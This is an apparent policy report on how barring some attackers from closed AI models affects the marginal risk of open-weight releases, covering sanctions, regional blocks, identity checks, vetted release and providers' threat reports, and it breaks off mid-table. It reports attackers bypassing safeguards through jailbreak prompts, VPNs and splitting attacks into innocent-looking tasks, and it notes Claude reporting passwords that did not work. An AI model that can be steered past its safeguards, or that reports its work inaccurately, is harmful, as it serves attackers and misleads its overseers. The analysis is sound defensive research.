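# Open-weight marginal risk when some attackers are barred from closed AI models

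## What is marginal risk, and why might it differ between attackers?

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist mostly of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own or rented computers, and change it. These are called open-weight models, and they include DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. These are called closed models, and users can reach them only through the provider's service. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 are examples.

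The difference matters for misuse because every request to a closed model passes through a service that the provider controls. The provider can refuse a request, watch for patterns of abuse, ban a user, or withdraw the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes experimental malware that security researchers have found. The malware contacts an AI service while it runs to get fresh code for evading antivirus software, and it loses that source of code once the provider suspends the attacker's account.

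None of this works on a downloaded copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can get distribution sites to stop offering a model but cannot revoke copies people already hold. Users can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites researchers who did this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

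An open release also reaches everybody at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, states that it comes "with no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others". Closed providers, by contrast, refuse to serve certain countries, check some users' identities and close accounts that they link to abuse. These rules keep some attackers out, at least on paper, which complicates the usual way of estimating how much harm an open release adds.

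### Marginal risk and its baseline

An open-weight model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so can public websites. Kapoor and colleagues used this example to argue that evidence of a model's dangerous abilities is not enough to show whether releasing it makes the world more dangerous. They proposed measuring marginal risk instead, which is the expected harm a release adds beyond the harm attackers could do without it. The baseline is the set of tools and models an attacker could use without the release. Kapoor and colleagues say this baseline can include closed models as well as older technology such as web search.

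Their method has six steps. One of the cases they tried it on was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources. Here the attackers are individual hackers, small groups and states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had tools that bombard a program with odd inputs until it breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit for testing break-ins.
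3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first and patch what they find, and companies pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully automated this work with one. Providers can monitor closed models better, but honest security staff also search for flaws, so a provider may struggle to tell the two apart.
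5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new. Language models had already extended the reach of one popular flaw-finding tool.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The main one here is that defenders keep better access to the best tools than attackers have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion is now out of date as a description of what AI can do. By the time of Bengio and colleagues' review, an AI system in a US government contest had found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The method used by Kapoor and colleagues has held up better, and with it they also found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models let people with no editing skill produce them.

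Steps two and three establish the baseline, and step four measures the release against it. Kapoor and colleagues usually take the world as it stands, but they allow for other baselines, including one in which the developer offers the same model through an API. The usual baseline shows what the release adds to everything already available. The API baseline shows what publishing the weights adds to selling access to the same model, which depends on how well the provider's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those safeguards hold, since users can get round them. The warning is fair, but it deals with attackers who are already customers, and those who cannot become customers pose a separate problem for the estimate.

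### Accessible to whom?

A common argument for openness uses closed models as the baseline. If they already offer a certain kind of help and a new open-weight model offers no more, releasing it adds little risk. Tse and colleagues state this more generally, saying that a model that only replicates capabilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere" carries minimal added risk. They scale their precautions accordingly, with the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for those that equal them, and lighter checks for those well below. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies define the risk they will tolerate in terms of marginal risk, so the argument can directly affect whether a model is released.

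The definition of marginal risk relies on an often unstated premise that the attacker can use closed models. Whether a model is "accessible" depends on who the attacker is.

Suppose a new open-weight model is exactly as capable as a closed model already on sale. A fraudster in a country that the closed model's provider serves has a paid account and uses the model to translate and polish scam emails. His requests look like ordinary correspondence, so the model fulfills them. The release gives him no new ability. A military hacking unit in a country that the provider refuses to serve has no account and drafts its phishing emails with an older, weaker open-weight model. The release gives this unit a better tool, and the marginal risk is the extra harm it can do with the new model compared with the old one.

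The marginal risk changes with the details of these examples. If the unit rents accounts from a reseller abroad, it already has the closed model's help, and the release adds much less. If its own country has an equally good model, the release may add nothing. For the fraudster, the release adds slightly more than nothing, because running a model on his own computer frees him from monitoring and the risk of a ban. The size of that benefit depends on how likely the provider was to catch him.

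Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable one, so its effect has to be judged actor by actor. The routes Commey lists include stealing the weights, copying a closed model's abilities by training on its answers, buying access through intermediaries, and using rival or foreign releases. A well-funded state group may have several of these routes, while an amateur or an underfunded defender may have none. The attackers whom providers work hardest to exclude therefore may not gain the most from an open release.

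In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested the model's grasp of hands-on biology and laboratory troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, so on that measure someone with full use of the closed model had nothing to gain. Zhang also reports that it performed comparably to open-weight models that anyone could already download, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, so an attacker barred from closed models would have gained little on this test either. OpenAI's researchers still concluded, according to Zhang, that the release could add new biological capabilities. Being barred from closed models changes which comparison matters, but whether it raises the marginal risk depends on what else the attacker has.

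### Skill, access and disagreement over baselines

Earlier work has recognized that marginal risk varies between attackers, but has mostly tied the variation to skill. NTIA judged it unclear how a model's size, the type of system and the actor's technical expertise might change the marginal risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said the marginal risk for cyberattacks was also unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and what the attackers could already do. It added that some attackers might not benefit, because hackers with working methods may not want to spend time and money replacing them.

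One passage in the NTIA chapter says that open weights reach people who otherwise could not use advanced AI for weapons work, either because closed models lack the capability or because these people cannot "jailbreak" them, meaning trick them into answering a forbidden request. Both explanations assume that the person can at least type a question into the closed model, so they leave out people whom the provider refuses to serve.

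Later schemes for sorting attackers also largely leave out access to closed models. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, mainly by what each could do with downloaded weights. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Some of these affect whether an attacker can get hold of a closed model, but access is not itself one of the six. An actor profile, or description of a kind of attacker, needs a separate entry for access because a capable military unit may have no account with a closed-model provider, while an unskilled fraudster may have a premium one.

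Even for a single attacker, analysts may disagree on the baseline. Zhang, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says that comparisons of marginal risk need shared counterfactual baselines, which are often difficult to establish. This is partly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. One analyst may assume that a rival would have published a similar model within weeks, while another may count only the models available on the day of release. Bengio and colleagues call the estimation of downstream risk "complex and context-dependent".

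They also raise the problem that each release may add little to the one before, yet ten releases together may add a great deal. This matters most for an attacker who depends on open-weight models, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A developer that compares its model with last month's open model will find a small increase each time, however much the attacker has gained since the first release.

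### Barred, without access, or refused

Three conditions are easy to run together when people say that an attacker "can't use" a closed model.

An attacker is barred if the law or a provider's rules forbid it to use a closed model, whether or not it gains access. Because this depends only on the rules, someone can establish it by reading them.

An attacker lacks access in fact when it has no working route to the model, which is often not the same as being barred by rule. A military unit with rented accounts is barred but has access, while someone whom no rule excludes may have no means of paying for the service. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for scoring the risks of different kinds of release, lists front companies, compromised accounts, insiders and indirect procurement as ways for sophisticated actors to reach even a service restricted to trusted customers. It gives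 such a service an exposure score of 0.001 for the lowest of five tiers of attacker and 0.090 for the highest, a ninetyfold difference. The proposal leaves the sourcing of these numbers to later work, so they are assumptions, not measurements. They still illustrate that the attackers a provider most wants to exclude are the hardest to keep out. However, the same scheme scores an ordinary public API at 1.00 for every tier, which implies that no attacker has trouble opening an account there.

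Finally, an attacker with a working account may still be refused. Refusals depend more on the request than on the customer. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get harmful answers anyway by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Some requests, like the fraudster's translations, also contain little that a filter could detect as harmful.

An analyst who assumes that no barred actor has access to closed models will leave those models out of the baseline and overstate what a release adds, while one who assumes that every account holder gets a model's full help will understate it.

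Effective access, a measure meant to avoid both errors, is the share of an actor's harmful tasks on which it gets usable help from a closed model despite blocks, bans and refusals. Because it is a fraction between zero and one, it can be used directly in a calculation of marginal risk. It has to be estimated for a particular set of tasks. The military unit with rented accounts may have high effective access for phishing emails but very little for writing malware, if the provider's filters catch those requests. If a closed model refuses every question a paying customer in good standing asks about growing a pathogen, that customer has no more effective access for that task than someone who could never open an account. An open-weight model with its refusals trained away could add as much to the customer's capability as to that of the person without an account.

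## Who is barred from closed models, and by what rules?

Most of the rules that bar people from closed models come from the companies that sell them, and some come from governments. There are four kinds of barriers. Sanctions and export laws forbid companies from dealing with certain people or letting certain technology reach them. Regional blocks are companies' own decisions not to serve particular countries. Identity checks (know-your-customer checks) require users to prove who they are. Finally, companies limit some of their strongest models to users they have approved.

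Each barrier depends on a different fact about the user, such as a name on a government list, a location, an owner or a professional affiliation, so one barrier can stop an attacker whom the others would let through. Usage policies, by contrast, apply to everyone. They forbid writing malware, for example, but they do not stop anyone from opening an account, and a provider usually enforces them by closing accounts after it finds abuse.

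### Sanctions and the groups they name

US sanctions mostly target people, companies and organisations that the Treasury Department lists by name, and an American company needs a licence to do business with any of them. Many of the listed organisations are non-state groups, such as Hezbollah, Islamic State, several Mexican drug cartels and Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime gang sanctioned in 2019. A few countries, including Iran, Cuba and North Korea, are under embargoes so broad that they cover nearly everyone living there.

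Sanctions apply to a person or group in any country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all serve Lebanon and Mexico, but none of them may lawfully sell an account to Hezbollah or to a listed cartel. Someone who signs up with a new email address and a cousin's bank card looks like any other subscriber, however, so the ban has little practical effect at sign-up unless the provider also checks identity. Sanctions also don't cover a ransomware gang that no government has named yet.

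US export law controls goods, software and technology, but until June 2026 it hardly restricted the use of closed models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, attributes this to Commerce Department advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. These said that using cloud software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. A person abroad who typed questions to a model on an American server therefore received nothing that the department counted as an export. Separate US limits on chips and rented computing power restrict who can train and run large models.

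### Regional blocks

The companies' own country lists exclude many people whom sanctions law does not bar from closed models, including most people in China. Each company publishes a list of the places it serves and offers no service elsewhere. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend the accounts of people who use its API outside the places it lists, or who offer it to others there. The table below compares OpenAI's API list and Google's Gemini API list, both as of June 2026, with Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* as of April.

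| Country or territory | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | No | Yes | No |
| Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Somalia, Sudan, Yemen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq, Lebanon, Pakistan, Vietnam | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three companies exclude the countries that Western governments most often accuse of state hacking. Their lists otherwise differ a good deal. Anthropic's is the strictest and leaves out about a dozen countries that both of the others serve. The lists also differ from US law. All three companies exclude China, although the United States has no general embargo on it. They also still excluded Syria in 2026, after the United States ended its Syria sanctions programme in mid-2025.

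The differences matter for particular attackers, such as the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. They are under US sanctions, so no American company may serve them. Anthropic's regional block would also stop them, but OpenAI and Google serve Yemen and have to distinguish the Houthis from other users there. Analysts who write that an attacker "cannot use closed models" because of its location should say which company's models they mean.

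They should also say which service they mean. On its page, Google suggests that people in unlisted places try the Gemini API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, so a country's absence from that list closes one route to Gemini but not necessarily all. OpenAI's withdrawal from China in 2024 is a fuller example of the same problem.

China was not on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many developers there used its tools through virtual private networks, which make traffic appear to come from another country. In June 2024 OpenAI sent these developers memos saying that it would start blocking them in July. Bloomberg described this as enforcement of an existing policy but could not establish what had prompted it (*OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China*, 2024). Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the block would start on July 9 and cover mainland China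 and Hong Kong. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) responded with notices inviting developers who used OpenAI's tools to switch to their products.

Microsoft, however, also sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models* (PYMNTS) reports a Microsoft spokesperson's statement that the Azure service had not changed and that eligible customers in China could still use models hosted outside the country. In October Microsoft closed the subscriptions of individuals in mainland China. *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI* (Feng) attributes this to local regulatory requirements and reports that enterprise customers remained eligible. So in late 2024 a Chinese company could openly use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, while OpenAI itself was refusing Chinese traffic.

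### The 50% ownership rule

Companies can also get around a location-based block by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from China and other restricted places were still using its services this way. On September 4, 2025, it therefore extended its ban to organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from places it does not serve, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

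Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their leaders prefer, so a subsidiary's work with Claude could serve the military. The companies might also train rival models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

Suppose a Shanghai company owns 80% of a software firm in Singapore. Anthropic's country list includes Singapore, so before September 2025 the list alone would not have excluded the firm, but the new rule does. If the Shanghai company owned exactly half, the firm would fall outside the explicit threshold of over 50%. The rule could still exclude it if it were under Chinese control in some other way, because the threshold is only one case of control. The rule concerns organisations, so it does not apply to a Chinese engineer living in Singapore with a personal account.

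Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that the rule change widened existing restrictions to cover such firms' overseas operations. The rule is aimed at companies, which have registered owners and usually want to stay within the terms of service. It does much less about a hacking group that registers no company, or registers one with a stand-in director. The change gave Anthropic a clear ground for refusing a customer, but did not by itself give it a way to find out who the customer was.

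### Identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents. TechRadar reported that users worried about what might happen to their data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions when the company may ask: when a user tries to reach "certain capabilities", during routine checks on the platform's integrity, and as part of other safety or compliance measures. Anthropic does not name the capabilities or publish how often it asks.

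A user asked to verify their identity must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies and digital IDs are not accepted. An outside firm, Persona Identities, collects and holds the documents. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a check for businesses, which must supply a legal name, an address and a registration number. This provides at least some information to compare with the ownership rule.

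The checks also help enforce the country list. A May 2026 version of the same page listed creating an account from an unsupported location as one of Anthropic's reasons for banning an account after verification. The August version lists only violations of the usage policy and terms of service, but those terms still prohibit use from unsupported regions.

OpenAI's ordinary checks work similarly. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services. Certain models and features always require verification. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says this requires physical ID from a country the company supports, and that each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. People who fail keep the access they already had, so these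 checks mostly restrict the extra features.

For sensitive work OpenAI asks for much more. Its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, gives approved users "reduced refusals", meaning that the model will help with security tasks it would normally decline. OpenAI has described the scheme as based on identity and trust. There are two tiers:

- Daybreak Blue is open to individuals as well as organisations, and covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Individuals need a paid plan, extra account security with a physical security key, and a verified identity, according to OpenAI, and the programme is not available in every region.
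- Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks on a client's own systems and controlled research into new vulnerabilities. Individuals cannot apply. As of late November 2026, OpenAI also required separate approval for its most specialised model in this field, GPT-6 Cyber, even from organisations already in the tier.

OpenAI has a separate procedure for biology, open only to organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation must also have someone responsible for monitoring insider threats, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI also provides a life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to what it calls trusted developers.

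These schemes can bar an actor from some uses of a model but not others. Two customers using the same model may get different answers to the same question about a software flaw because only one has Daybreak switched on. An attacker who fails the checks keeps his account and loses effective access only for the tasks that OpenAI considers most dangerous.

A check can also confirm only who someone is. A fraudster with a clean record and a genuine passport will pass.

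### The export-control order of June 2026

For a little under three weeks in June 2026, the US government imposed a much blunter barrier. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to only a small number of partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

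The government learned of this and acted on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Technically, it was a licence requirement that meant Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission before giving any foreign person access. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter.

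Americans also lost access, although the order did not bar them. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The identity checks it had begun in April could not have solved this, because they had reached only selected users and accepted driving licences, which do not normally show citizenship. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls on users' nationality.

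The order's legal basis surprised lawyers. Anthropic received the order in an "is-informed" letter, which the government uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation about the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported capabilities gave the concern about military intelligence some factual support, but it found no precedent for using the regulation to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

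Mayer Brown also notes that the letter treated access to a model over the internet as an export, contrary to the department's earlier opinions, while Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning. It made what was in effect an argument about marginal risk, that withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little if the same help was already available from other models. It tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify them. Every model it tested could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

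GPT-5.5 is a fair baseline for someone in Canada, where OpenAI offers service, but a poor one for a military hacker in a country OpenAI refuses to serve, and the cited regulation was aimed at people like him. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so the American country lists do not apply to it. Because it was among the models that passed, Anthropic's argument also works for barred foreigners. The argument still covers only the vulnerabilities in one report. It does not show what a better bypass of Fable 5 might have produced, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer.

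The government eased the order in stages. On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access first. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. The government may have restored the more dangerous version first because it knew who the users were, whereas Fable 5's users were the general public.

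On June 30 the department withdrew the order for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. In explaining the withdrawal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could bring the restrictions back.

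No nationality bar on the two models has been in force under that order since then. An estimate of marginal risk made today should not count the bar as an obstacle to attackers, but it might allow for some chance that another will be imposed at a few hours' notice.

### Release to vetted users only

The Mythos partners who were the first to regain access belonged to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives its strongest cybersecurity model to organisations that will use it for defence. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, so the public already had much of the same system, without the abilities that Fable's filters block.

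OpenAI did something similar that month with GPT-5.6. Sobhan reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, gave the model to vetted partners first and delayed the full public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The restriction was temporary, and by late November OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol among its earlier mainline models, which ordinary customers could use with standard safeguards.

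Some models are closed to all outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was making heavy use of an internal model it did not plan to release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a November 30 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced a broader restriction. The company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, though models already on sale are not affected. The essay also announced a delay in training the company's next model, and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) led with that delay. The release pause matters more for marginal risk in the short run because it determines which finished models the public can use.

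Vetted release excludes nearly everyone, though it is often discussed alongside regional blocks as if it mainly excluded hostile states. A teenager in Ohio, a fraud gang in Lagos and a Russian intelligence officer all lack an account with Mythos 5. When the strongest closed models go only to vetted users, the baseline for almost every attacker, under government sanctions or not, is lower than those models' test scores suggest.

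Suppose a developer is about to publish an open-weight model that matches Mythos 5, the best closed model, at exploiting software flaws. Because the two perform equally, the framework of Tse and colleagues would call only for standard tests. But hardly any attacker can use Mythos 5. A criminal with a paid account can use Fable 5, whose filters block most of this work, so the release would give him roughly what those filters withhold. A hacking unit without any closed-model account would gain the difference between the new model and whatever it was using before. A comparison with Mythos 5 misses both gains, though the unit's may be larger.

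The gain from an open-weight model can also depend on how long a restriction lasts. GPT-5.6 was limited to partners for a while before it went on general sale. If someone had published an equally good open-weight model in the meantime, paying customers would have had its ordinary abilities early, and that part of their gain would have ended once they could buy GPT-5.6. People in countries that OpenAI does not serve would have kept the whole gain. If a restriction is permanent, as the one on Mythos 5's full cyber abilities has been so far, neither group's gain ends this way.

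Most people who get past vetting do so through a partner organisation, either as dishonest employees or as intruders on its network. This is why OpenAI wants its biology customers to monitor for insider threats.

| Barrier | Whom it binds | Whom it misses | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Named people, companies and groups, including militant organisations, cartels and cybercrime gangs; nearly all residents of embargoed countries | Criminals whom no government has named; listed groups that sign up under other people's names | The US Treasury, by penalising providers, which must screen their own customers |
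| Export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 12–30, 2026) | All foreign nationals by its terms; in practice, at first, every user of the two models | Users of all other models; everyone since its withdrawal | The US Commerce Department, with Anthropic shutting off access |
| Regional blocks | People and organisations in countries missing from a provider's list | Attackers in served countries; customers of another company that sells the same model | Each provider, for its own service |
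| Anthropic's ownership rule | Organisations anywhere that are under the control of an unsupported region, including through stakes above 50% | Individuals; firms that hide their owners | Anthropic |
| Identity checks | Users whom the provider selects, and applicants for sensitive uses | Accounts that never face a check; malicious users with genuine documents | Each provider, with outside firms such as Persona |
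| Vetted release | Everyone without approval, sanctioned or not | Dishonest insiders at approved organisations, and intruders on their networks | The provider, sometimes at the government's request |

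## What do providers' threat reports show about state-linked users?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish threat reports describing misuse they have found and the accounts they have closed in response. Many of the users in these reports were in countries that the company does not serve, and some were working for those countries' governments. The reports are therefore the best public evidence on how well access restrictions work, although the companies write them mainly to warn other defenders and to show that they police their own products.

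### How a company finds and names a user

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six stages of the work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Detection often starts with software that scans requests for signs of abuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report, describes a request for help with a grant application that one of the company's filters blocked that May. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries that Anthropic excludes. Other cases begin with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, pointed Anthropic to a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation after OpenAI shared a warning about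 repeat offenders on its own service.

Providers have an advantage over outside investigators in attribution, or working out who is behind the accounts, because they can see what users type and when. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They prompted ChatGPT in the simplified characters used in mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours, so OpenAI judged that they were probably on the mainland. Three Iranian propaganda operations were easier to attribute because their staff repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their job was, even though they hid their location from Anthropic with virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers.

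Companies often attach confidence levels to their attributions, and these can differ between parts of the same attribution. Anthropic had high confidence that two groups of accounts monitoring Chinese dissidents belonged to one actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients. It described an operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria as government-aligned without qualification, but had low confidence that the operator was a contractor rather than Chinese state security itself. OpenAI uses phrases such as "likely" and "very likely". Google matches activity to hacking groups it already tracks, such as APT42, which it considers backed by the Iranian government.

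Some attributions rest on two inferences. Anthropic said that a Russian espionage operation was consistent with public reporting on a group called Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies have attributed that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

Several of the most alarming cases may not involve a state. Anthropic describes a long-running espionage operation in the Chinese city of Changsha whose members included two undergraduates. Its targets included foreign governments, but Anthropic does not say that the group worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic also describes a Russian team that used Claude to build software for a swarm of armed drones. The team claimed defence ministry funding, but Anthropic could not verify this and assessed that the members were freelancers. Both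 groups were barred by location, so their cases are evidence about regional blocks, but an analyst should not count them as state-linked.

After a provider identifies an operation, it bans the accounts it can link to that operation, adjusts its filters and watches for the same people coming back. It may also give technical details to governments and other companies. Last, it publishes some of the cases, but not all.

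### What the companies have reported since 2024

OpenAI began its series of threat reports in February 2024. Working with Microsoft, it closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models for tasks such as translating documents, researching public sources and fixing code, and OpenAI thought they had gained little beyond what ordinary tools could provide. OpenAI did not offer its services in any of the four countries, so even this first report described users its rules already excluded.

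OpenAI's 2026 reports mostly cover propaganda and fraud. In February, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, which the model refused to do. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on similar work, and OpenAI inferred from them that the campaign had gone ahead without its model.

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group likely worked at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, and produced posts blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. The other used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution its members belonged to. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence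 campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank whose "sovereignty" index flattered Russia. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website came from elsewhere on the internet. The users in all three operations reached ChatGPT through VPNs.

Google's reports have a wider scope because the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as well as on misuse of Gemini models. The February edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) names groups from China, Iran and North Korea that used Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and debug malware. One Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week, but the model did not comply with its requests for capabilities that break Google's rules. Google concluded that no state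 group had yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities".

The tone of Google's tracker had changed by the May edition, which describes "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code that exploits them. GTIG also found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It believed AI had helped to develop the exploit, the first such case it had found, but did not think the criminals had used Gemini. The edition also covers services that resell or pool access to premium models.

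The September edition, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, found that both criminals and state groups increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks, as reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). The November edition, the latest, describes a further move from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work together with little supervision. Both editions cover other companies' tools as well as Gemini. A state group's appearance in them therefore does not prove that it had access to Gemini or any other closed model, because it might have run the whole operation on a model it downloaded.

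Anthropic's cases nearly always concern its own service, so they are more useful as evidence of access. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a Chinese group that used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. In November 2025, the company reported that in mid-September it had detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. It assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. They broke into a few of the targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions, although Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

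Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the autonomous style of attack it documented in November 2025 has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including criminals and lone activists.

### Ten cases

The table takes ten cases from the three series. "Blocked" refers to the provider in that row.

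| Actor and country | Blocked? | Provider | Use of the model | Time before the ban | Gain, according to the provider | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hacking group, China (2025) | Yes | Anthropic | Attacks on about 30 organisations | Not stated; the investigation took ten days | AI did 80–90% of the work | Not stated |
| Espionage group consistent with Midnight Blizzard, Russia | Yes | Anthropic | Phishing, data theft, and rebuilding malware when security products caught it | Not stated | Automated much of an operation against more than 20 organisations | Not stated |
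| Two domestic security units, Iran | Yes | Anthropic | Surveillance software and analysis of 155,216 tweets | Not stated | Code, speed, engineering skill and analysis | Not stated |
| Weapons cell in northern Yemen, state link not stated | Yes | Anthropic | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Not stated | Claude Code took the place of software engineers; a field test appears to have failed | Not stated |
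| Consultant for the state intelligence service, Mali | Yes | Anthropic | A phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards | Not stated | Claude did most of the engineering | Not stated |
| Operator linked to government officials, United Arab Emirates | No | Anthropic | Propaganda, ghost-written UN testimony, files on critics | Not stated; hundreds of sessions | One person ran five lines of work at once | Not stated |
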